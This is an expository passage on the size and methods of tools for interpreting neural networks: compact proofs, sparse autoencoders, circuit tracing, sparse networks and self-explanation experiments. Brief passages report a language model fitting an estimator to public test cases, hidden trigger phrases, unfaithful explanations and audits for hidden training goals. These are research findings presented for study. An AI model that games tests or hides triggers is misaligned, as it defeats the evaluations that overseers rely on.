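The waves don't have to be perfect cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from square waves, or from a mixture of square waves and cosines, also reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows. These proofs concern idealised weights, so to explain a particular trained network, an inspector also has to show that its weights are close enough to the ideal ones that the differences don't matter.

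Much of the network's size comes from its ReLU neurons, not the task. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that two neurons are enough if they use a sine function instead of ReLU. One can compute the sine of the total angle and the other its cosine, and together they give every answer c a score of cos(2π(a + b − c)/p). In a ReLU network that adds m numbers, the number of neurons has to grow in proportion to m. A large ReLU network for this task may therefore have a short explanation.

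How well a network can be understood seems to depend more on whether it has learned a general rule than on its size. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a way to translate small transformers, the type of network behind language models, into short programs. On tasks such as sorting and counting, the networks that suited this method were exactly those that still worked on inputs longer than any they had seen in training. The same was mostly true of networks trained to recognise patterns in strings, with five exceptions. The test for suitability only required a simplified copy to agree with the original network on 90% of cases, so the resulting programs may not match the networks exactly.

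### Compact proofs

A proof about a network can measure how well someone understands it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 copies of a transformer with about 8,300 parameters to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The copies averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers then wrote programs that read a network's weights and compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They measured the length of each proof by the FLOPs its program used.

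Running the network on all 64<sup>4</sup> lists, nearly 17 million, gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. Shorter proofs depend on knowing how the network works. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. Since attention takes a weighted average, several wrong numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. So the researchers only had to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the list and one other.

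| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without a better way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The "better way" in the table tightens the limit that comes from taking the worst case of two quantities separately. If one quantity is known to barely change with some of its inputs, the program can split off the part that varies. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy for the same number of FLOPs.

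Gross and colleagues compared 102 kinds of proof. Shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter when the simplified description was closer to the actual network. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof that dealt with the copying step, which was also the step they hadn't fully explained.

The shortest proofs had the same problem as ARC's analysis of the 432-parameter network. Each simplification introduces small errors. The researchers could see that these errors mostly cancel out in the actual network, but without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof must allow for the worst case. For example, a hundred errors of one unit each add up to about ten if their signs are random, but the proof must allow for 100. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger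 than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. They suggest accepting guarantees for the typical case instead of the worst case, which is also the aim of ARC's estimators.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test for explanations of any kind. The inspector gives a program the explanation and the network's weights, and the program returns a guarantee about the network's performance. A vague or inaccurate explanation gives a weak guarantee or a long proof. The test assesses only explanations of performance, so it can miss true findings about how a network works that don't help prove its accuracy.

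*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied the method to trained networks. It interprets the sum over neurons as an estimate of the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying the curve's height at one phase. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the phases and their weights limit the estimate's error. This limit is the same for every a, b and c, so one calculation covers all the combinations, of which there are more than a million when p = 101. The time the calculation takes grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Here an explanation replaced a search through the inputs, and the inspector needed at most a modest multiple of the time it takes to read the target network.

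### What the inspectors lacked

The 432-parameter network shows that a large inspector isn't sufficient. Its inspectors could store the weights millions of times over and run the network on billions of lists to measure its accuracy. They immediately met the least demanding standard of understanding, which is being able to run the network, but they couldn't explain why its accuracy is 95.3%.

The researchers had no way to divide the dense part of the network into pieces with short summaries, or to work out how the errors in those summaries combine. More storage would not solve either problem, and more computing time helps little when the number of cases grows exponentially. ARC expects a solution to combine its analysis of individual neurons with the symmetry arguments from the 32-parameter network, and to do so mostly by algorithm.

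Wu and colleagues suspect that estimating the behaviour of trained networks will require a record of training, because the finished weights alone may not be enough to tell which structure matters. They also don't know whether an estimator can match sampling at high precision on narrow networks, even when the weights are random. ARC's networks are both trained and narrow, so both difficulties may apply to them.

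The obstacle may also be the inspectors' skill. Attempts by a few researchers and two readers working in their spare time are a weak test, and a more capable inspector might see a simple pattern that they missed. AI systems can do such searches cheaply, but so far the results are mixed. One entrant in the White-Box Estimation Challenge left almost all the research to language models, which worked through 69 ideas that failed. The entrant also caught one of the models fitting its estimator to the public test cases.

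ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks its networks perform, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to explain these networks first. It also thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. A researcher who only wants to find particular circuits in a language model can accept the first point and still start with the language model.

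## The size of the tools used on language models

To find a circuit in a language model, researchers have to divide the model into parts with recognisable functions. Single neurons rarely work as parts, because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder or a similar auxiliary network instead, which is often several times larger than the model being studied.

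### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent five features. If each feature needed its own neuron, only two would fit. But the values of the two neurons mark a point on a plane, and the network can give each feature its own direction on that plane, 72 degrees from the next. When a feature is present, the point moves one unit in that feature's direction. A later layer reads the feature by measuring how far the point lies in that direction.

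| Features present | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the later layer ignores readings below 0.5, it correctly identifies A when A is alone. When A and C are present together, the only reading above 0.5 is for B, which is absent. The packing works only if few features are present at once.

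Researchers call this packing superposition, and it works much better in large layers. Two random directions in a list of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by only about 1/64, so 100 other active features disturb a reading by about 10/64, or 0.16. A layer can therefore hold far more features than it has neurons, as long as each input involves only a small share of them.

The unpacked version is larger than the packed one. For a layer of two neurons, the five directions take ten numbers to write down. If the next layer also has two neurons, four weights connect the layers, but there are 25 possible connections between five features in one layer and five in the next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis that an ordinary network approximates a much larger network with few connections. If that is right, writing out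 the larger network produces a description bigger than the original network.

The 25 connections don't have to be stored, though. A program can compute each one from the four weights and the directions at its two ends, so only the directions take extra storage.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. It contains a dictionary with many more entries than there are activations, and each entry has two lists of weights. The program multiplies the entry's encoder list by the activations, adds a constant and compares the total with a threshold. If the total is higher, the entry is active with that strength. Otherwise its strength is zero. The decoder list is the entry's direction. To rebuild the original activations, the program multiplies the direction of each active entry by its strength and adds up the results:

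f = σ(W<sub>enc</sub> x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub> f + b<sub>dec</sub>

Here x is the list of activations, f the list of strengths, σ the function that replaces totals below the threshold with zero, and x̂ the reconstruction. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic training objective as minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖<sub>0</sub>, where ‖f‖<sub>0</sub> is the number of active entries and λ is the penalty for each one. Using an entry lowers this total only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ, so training favours reconstructions that need only a few entries.

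Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate an entry most and labels it, for example "city names". In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues trained language models to write such labels. They used dictionaries that other researchers had built for the reference model. These dictionaries have 131,072 entries after each layer, 32 times as many as the 4,096 activations they describe.

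Each dictionary has 131,072 entries with two lists of 4,096 weights per entry, or about 1.07 billion parameters. Its constants and thresholds add fewer than 300,000. The 32 dictionaries, one after each layer, have 34 billion parameters in total, more than four times as many as the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the dictionaries take up 69 GB and the model takes up 16 GB.

The gap in computation is smaller. A program that applies all the encoder lists uses about 34 billion FLOPs per token, roughly twice as many as the model itself. Rebuilding the activations adds almost nothing to this total, because it uses only the active entries.

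The width of a dictionary is a choice. Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, has widths from about 16,000 to about a million entries. On the reference model, the same widths would give very different totals:

| Entries per dictionary | Parameters in one dictionary | Parameters for 32 layers | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.13 billion | 4.3 billion | 0.5 times |
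| 131,072 | 1.07 billion | 34 billion | 4.3 times |
| 1,048,576 | 8.6 billion | 275 billion | 34 times |

The tools become larger than the model when their dictionaries reach about 30,500 entries per layer, or a million in total. McDougall and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders introduce errors, that narrower ones completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

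### The cost of Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools released in December 2025, covers five models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that building it involved training more than a trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data. The five models together have about 44 billion parameters, so the tools are more than 20 times as large. The stored data takes up over a million times as much space as the models' weights would at 16 bits.

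Inspecting one model doesn't require all of this. McDougall and colleagues trained most of the dictionaries in several versions with different numbers of active entries, made separate copies for the chat versions of the models, and covered three places in each layer.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the first Gemma Scope, which covered the earlier Gemma 2 models, used about 15% of the compute that went into training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The company also reported saving about 20 pebibytes of activations, which is far more storage than the model itself needs.

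### Circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain but doesn't show how a layer produced them. To study this, researchers train transcoders, which work like sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a feed-forward step from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Each entry needs a separate decoder list for every layer it writes to, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers.

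A cross-layer transcoder with 131,072 entries per layer on the reference model would have an average of 16.5 decoder lists per entry and about 300 billion parameters, 38 times as many as the model. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million entries for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They then built a replacement model, in which the transcoder replaces the feed-forward steps. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. The largest transcoders had normalised reconstruction errors of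 about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku.

To explain the original model's output on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back in as fixed numbers, called error nodes, and copy the attention patterns from the original. With these held constant, one entry's influence on another can be calculated by simple multiplication, so a program can draw a graph of which entries contributed to the output and by how much.

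*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed entries for Dallas activating entries for Texas, which helped to activate entries for saying "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas entries in the original model and activated entries for California instead, it answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step was in the model and not only in the tool.

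Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some failures come from the error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from. Other failures have nothing to do with the size of the dictionary. Haiku picked option B, 1945, when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to an entry that is active on text following "(b)", but not to whatever identified 1945 as correct. That computation happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

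The replacement may also compute the right output in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the 18-layer model and its replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions score 1). The differences grew over the following layers, and replacements with larger dictionaries matched the model slightly less well.

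### The price of a complete dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million entries for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs. That is about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip, or 1% of the compute needed to train Gemma 2 itself. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, the transcoder would have about 380 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as Gemma 2.

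A complete dictionary would need many more entries. It would also need more training text, because an entry can form only if its feature appears often enough. A feature found once in a billion tokens would occur about three times in that run. Ameisen and colleagues lengthened training almost in proportion to the number of entries, so a dictionary with ten times as many entries takes nearly 100 times as much compute to train. At that rate, 50 million entries would take almost as much compute as training the reference model, and 500 million almost 100 times as much.

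These figures are extrapolations that depend on how many features a model has, which nobody has measured. In May 2024, after training dictionaries with up to 34 million entries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic similarly concluded that finding the full set of features with its methods at the time would take vastly more computation than training the model had.

Adding entries also changes what they mean. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no entry that was active on all of them, because each entry covered only some of the contexts. Entries became more specific as the dictionary grew, a pattern known as feature splitting. This makes it doubtful that there is a fixed number of features for a complete dictionary to list.

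### Looking entries up

Defenders of large dictionaries can reply that nobody has to hold a whole one in mind. On an average token, only 235 of the 30 million entries in Haiku's transcoder were active, and a person could look those up as needed.

For the reference model, it takes 17 bits to identify one of 131,072 dictionary entries. If 100 entries are active and each strength takes 8 bits, the description of one token's activations takes 2,500 bits, compared with 65,536 for the activations themselves. This inspector therefore needs less working memory than the target uses at the same point, even though its stored dictionary is larger.

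The graphs can also be small. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default settings cut the graph to 55 nodes. The completeness score, which measures how much of the influence on the nodes comes from entries rather than errors, was 0.70 for this graph and 0.87 for a version with 236 nodes.

However, an entry can matter because it is inactive. Haiku has entries for being unable to answer, and entries for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, an inspector has to find these "can't answer" entries among tens of millions of inactive ones and work out why they were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant entries by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up Michael Batkin, which worked because they already suspected what to look for.

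The reply also covers only one input at a time. An inspector who wants to rule out a behaviour on every input can't ignore an entry just because it is inactive on most inputs. The entry that matters for the hidden trigger phrase might never have become active during the dictionary's training.

### Networks with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train networks with little superposition. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

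They then gave the networks 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention step copies that value to the end of the string.

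Another circuit determines how many brackets the network closes by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Based on this explanation, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. Very long lists caused the same error in dense networks of similar ability, which suggests that some of what researchers learn from sparse networks also applies to dense ones.

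*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding to single weights. It compares weight-sparse transformers with dense ones, including Pythia-70m, a small public language model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks can be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse networks, which are easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If this held for a network as capable as the reference model, training it would take between 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs. Better software could reduce the extra compute, because many neurons stop working during training and current programs don't take full advantage of the zeros. But Gao and colleagues think sparse networks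 will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A sparse network needn't take up much storage, even if it is very wide. Suppose only 10 million of its 10 billion weights are nonzero. Each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits for its position and 16 for its value, so the network fits in 34 MB. Storing every weight, zeros included, would take 20 GB.

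Sparse networks can also serve as tools for inspecting existing dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with small translators called bridges that convert each network's activations into the other's. They found a channel in the sparse network that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, changed its value, and carried the change across the bridge. The dense network then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on line endings in Python. They describe these results as preliminary.

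### Splitting up the weights

Another approach keeps the trained network and divides its weights into simpler pieces that add up to the original. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Given the input (1, 1), the original returns (4, 4), which comes entirely from the first piece. Given (1, −1), it returns (2, −2), which comes entirely from the second. Someone explaining either output needs to read only one piece.

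*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies this idea to whole networks. It defines a network's mechanisms as the set of pieces that gives the shortest description of the network's behaviour per input. The pieces should add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed for any one input.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses description length to decide which pieces to group. An inspector has to name the groups involved in an output and then read them. With k groups, each name takes log<sub>2</sub> k bits. Suppose there are 1,024 pieces, each its own group, so each name takes ten bits. If two pieces are always active together, merging them saves ten bits each time and adds no reading. If they are rarely active together, merging them means the inspector will often have to read a piece that did nothing. A setting controls how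 much weight the method gives to reading.

In principle, such a description need not be longer than the network, since it only rearranges the weights. But the method minimises the length of the description for each input, which doesn't limit the total length of the pieces. A piece of the simplest kind for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers, so 2,048 pieces contain as many numbers as the matrix. If the matrix holds more than 2,048 mechanisms in superposition, the pieces take up more space than the weights, unless they share some structure.

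If the pieces add up exactly to the network's weights, they account for every weight. This is an advantage over a dictionary, whose reconstruction error belongs to none of its entries. Using only the pieces active on an input can still give a slightly different output, so an exact sum doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation of what the network does on each input.

### Necessity or an inefficient method

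Much of the size of today's dictionaries comes from how researchers build them. When McDougall and colleagues combined single-layer dictionaries into a multi-layer one, they found entries from different layers that represented roughly the same concept, and had to devise a way to skip the duplicates. Thirty-two separate dictionaries for the reference model probably store many concepts several times. Researchers can also reduce computation by skipping inactive entries. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that this could cut the FLOPs for a cross-layer transcoder by a factor of up to half the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues already use a version of it.

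Adding a dictionary to the target also increases the total Kolmogorov complexity very little, because a few kilobytes of code could have the target generate text and then train all 69 GB of dictionaries on its activations. The result would be the same every time if the random seed were fixed and the arithmetic exact. Storing the dictionaries saves an inspector from repeating that computation. An inspector short of storage could train one dictionary at a time, use it and delete it.

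The case that the inspector must be larger than the model is stronger if it needs every feature written out and ready to consult. Each entry for the reference model takes 8,192 numbers, so a list of more than a million entries is longer than the weights, unless someone finds a more compact way to write down directions. A model that has memorised a gigabyte of facts could plausibly need that many. But because of feature splitting, the number of features found depends partly on the dictionary, so we can't yet use it to tell how large a list the model itself requires.

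Making the tools larger has also not been enough to understand a language model. Larger dictionaries had smaller reconstruction errors, but they didn't explain attention, their entries became narrower, and the replacement model's responses to changes matched the original model's slightly less closely.

To reduce the computation needed, Gao and colleagues suggest a bridged sparse network that covers only a narrow range of behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception or refusal. They also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

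## Experiments that vary the inspector

Researchers can test the claim about size directly by keeping the target the same and changing the inspector. Language models make this easy, because one model can now do much of the work of inspecting another. An explainer model receives data from inside the target, such as a single neuron's activations, and describes it in words. In the first large experiment of this kind, the explainer was much larger than its target.

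### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 is almost certainly many times larger, though OpenAI has never published its size.

For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages of text with the neuron's activation on every token and wrote a short explanation, such as "names of cities". Given the explanation but not the activations, GPT-4 then guessed how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, so an explanation that allowed perfect guesses would score 1.

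According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. The average score rose with the explainer's capability, but even GPT-4 did worse than people. The method also worked poorly on larger target models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

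More capable explainers wrote better explanations, and larger targets were harder to explain, as the claim about size predicts. But the experiment limited every explainer in ways that extra size can't fix. GPT-4 saw only text and activations, not GPT-2's weights. OpenAI also asked for short explanations, although a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may not have one. Other researchers found high error rates in GPT-4's most confident explanations, and changing a neuron had little or none of the effect that its explanation implied.

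Using a large model to explain a smaller one nevertheless became the usual practice, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes.

### Training a model to explain itself

Li and colleagues tried explainers that were no larger than the target. They wanted to know whether a model has privileged access, meaning that it can learn to explain its own internals better than other models can. Their main target was the reference model, and they trained five explainers:

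- the reference model itself
- Llama 3 8B, its predecessor, which has the same design and very similar training
- the instruction-tuned version of the reference model
- Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba
- Llama-3.1-70B, from the same family as the target but nearly nine times larger

The target's weights stayed fixed throughout. "Itself" therefore means a copy of the target that has since learned to write explanations.

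Most of the training consisted of questions about features. A feature's direction in the reference model is a list of 4,096 numbers, the same form in which the model receives each token. Li and colleagues wrote a question, such as what a direction at a certain layer encodes, and inserted the direction where a token's list would normally go. They trained the explainer to answer with the feature's label. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of mostly machine-written labels.

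The 70B model's activations are lists of 8,192 numbers, so the model needed a connecting layer, a grid of weights that converts the target's activations into that format. In one version, this layer started from random weights. In another, Li and colleagues first trained it to convert the target's activations into those the 70B model produces on the same text.

They scored the explainers on 1,550 features held out of training. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each answer matched the feature's label, and they converted its scores to a 0–100 scale. They also used a separate simulator score, much like OpenAI's.

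They also tested the explainers on material unlike anything in their training. One test used all the activations for a token of ordinary web text, which usually contain many features at once. Another used the difference between the activations for two similar sentences.

| Explainer | Held-out features, judge | Held-out features, simulator | Raw activations, simulator | Differences, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
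| Reference model itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained connecting layer | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random connecting layer | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

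The 70B model never beat the target by more than the margin of error. It tied the target on the simulator score for held-out features and was far behind on raw activations, where copying the label of the most similar training feature worked better. Even an untrained copy of the target, prompted to define the inserted activation as if it were a word, scored 43.3 on raw activations. That score uses the best of five attempts per activation, so it somewhat overstates the untrained model's performance.

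### How fair the comparison was

Li and colleagues trained the 70B model with LoRA, a lighter form of training than most of the other models received, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. When they trained the smaller reference model the same way, its score on held-out features barely changed, at 76.0 instead of 76.2. LoRA could still have lowered the 70B model's score.

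The connecting layer mattered more. Giving it a head start in training raised the 70B model's score on held-out features by ten points and made its score on raw activations 2.7 times higher. An even better connection might close the rest of the gap, so these scores are best read as a lower bound on what a larger inspector can do. Li and colleagues didn't report the same head start for Qwen3-8B, which may partly explain its lower score.

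The labels were also unreliable. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 answers that the judge had scored at zero and found the explainer at fault in only about 27. In about 43, the label was poor. For instance, one feature is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not", which the explainer correctly described as phrases that make comparisons or contrasts, but the label described technical terms about computation. In the remaining cases, the judge made a mistake or the feature was too rare to describe well.

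The published labels got 43.3 on the simulator score, slightly below the reference model (45.1) and the better version of the 70B model (45.2), both of which had learned from labels like these. This makes the 70B model's tie with the reference model hard to interpret, because noise in the test may obscure differences between good explainers.

An explainer the size of its target also depends on larger systems during training. The dictionaries that supplied the features are larger than the reference model, and other language models wrote the labels. A model explaining itself needs less of this training data. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the total, the reference model reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

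### Predicting what a change will do

A label describes the inputs that activate a feature but not what the network does with the feature. The other two kinds of question Li and colleagues asked were about causes.

In one kind of task, the explainer has to predict the effect of activation patching. The target reads a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the answer will change, and to what. In the other kind, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

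| Target | Explainer | Patching, exact prediction | Hint removal, exact prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | itself | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | itself | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being the better explainer. Training was essential, since without it both models made exact predictions about themselves less than 10% of the time.

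Reading the activations accounted for only part of the patching result. When Li and colleagues withheld the inserted activation during training, Qwen3-8B still predicted its own output 59.9% of the time, more often than Llama predicted Qwen's output with the activation. A copy of the target tends to give the same answer as the target to the unaltered sentence, which may explain much of its advantage.

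### Shared structure

These results support a counterargument to the claim that an inspector must be larger than its target. An inspector doesn't have to build a model of the target from scratch if it already works the same way. A copy of the reference model has the same weights as the target, so it can use them to interpret the target's activations without storing a second set. Training only has to teach it to put the result into words.

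The Kolmogorov complexity of the reference model, meaning the length of the shortest program that reproduces it from nothing, may be up to 11.24 GB. If the program can consult an identical copy, it needs only the instruction "print the copy". The amount an inspector must add to what it already contains is the relevant quantity, and it depends on the inspector's similarity to the target as well as its size.

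Li and colleagues measured this similarity by comparing the models' activations on the same text. By one of their measures, Llama 3 8B was 97% similar to the reference model, the instruction-tuned version 85%, the 70B model with its pre-trained connecting layer 21%, and Qwen3-8B 0.1%. More similar models generally wrote better descriptions, with a few exceptions, such as the 70B model's good simulator score. For this task, a closely related 8B model was a better inspector than a 70B model with a different internal format.

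Skill still matters among inspectors that are similar to the target. When Li and colleagues repeated the feature test with Google's Gemma 2 9B as the target, the base model scored 43.5 at explaining itself, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1. The two are the same size, and the instruction-tuned version is slightly less similar to the target. However, it is presumably better at following instructions and writing descriptions.

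An inspector that shares structure with the network needs much less storage, but it still faces limits on computing time. If a network has a hidden trigger phrase, a copy of the network also contains the trigger, but the copy would take as long as any other inspector to find the phrase by trying inputs. A human inspector doesn't get the storage saving, because a brain has little in common with a language model's layers.

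### Self-prediction and its critics

If a model has privileged access, it should also be good at predicting its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option, without first writing the answers out. They then trained a second model on the first one's recorded behaviour and compared how well the two predicted it.

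Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behavior and each other's, and every model predicted itself more accurately than the other models did. Each model in a pair, such as GPT-4o and Llama 70B, was trained to predict the other, so a difference in ability couldn't explain the result. A model that relied only on its training examples would have no consistent advantage at predicting itself. The advantage appeared on simple tasks, but the researchers couldn't produce it on more complex ones.

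Some critics suspect that such results mainly reflect how well models learn correlations from examples. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald compared models' answers to grammar questions with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. They found no evidence of privileged access, because a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

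Li and colleagues found that the reference model's predecessor explained it about as well as it explained itself. This is compatible with the argument from shared structure, since it suggests that a model's advantage in explaining itself comes from similarity and not from a special kind of self-knowledge. Either explanation makes little difference to the question of size, because neither a copy nor a close relative is larger than the target.

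### Explanations that help someone else predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that models give when users simply ask for them. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, most from public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. The two questions in a pair differ in only a few details, such as a patient's age.

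A model answers one question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer another question, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues report the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%.

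The figure ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The predictors also came from other families.

| Model family | Errors removed by the model's own explanations | Errors removed by another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
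| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better than another model's in all five families, even when the other model was stronger. Some of the advantage might come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models don't write any and still had an advantage. The advantage was small, since another model's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. The predictor therefore probably benefited mostly from reasoning that any capable model would find plausible for that answer.

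Explanations became more useful with each step up in size among the six Qwen 3 models, and the Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend. The commercial models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of capability.

Some explanations also made predictions worse. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose not to swerve a car that would hit four men, and explained that it was following a principle of not acting. When the men and women in the scenario changed places, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues measured how often an explanation led all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 7.4% for a version with 32 billion. The models in these tests had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithful explanations would be from models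 that did.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Li and colleagues trained their explainers on a few fixed kinds of question, but other researchers have trained models to answer open-ended questions about a target's activations. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes two examples. In LatentQA (2024), a language model receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. Activation Oracles (2025) extended the method to a much wider range of training tasks, and this variety contributed most to the oracles' ability to answer new kinds of question. On several auditing tasks, in which the inspector tries to discover something that the target's training has hidden, the best oracles matched other methods that look inside the target.

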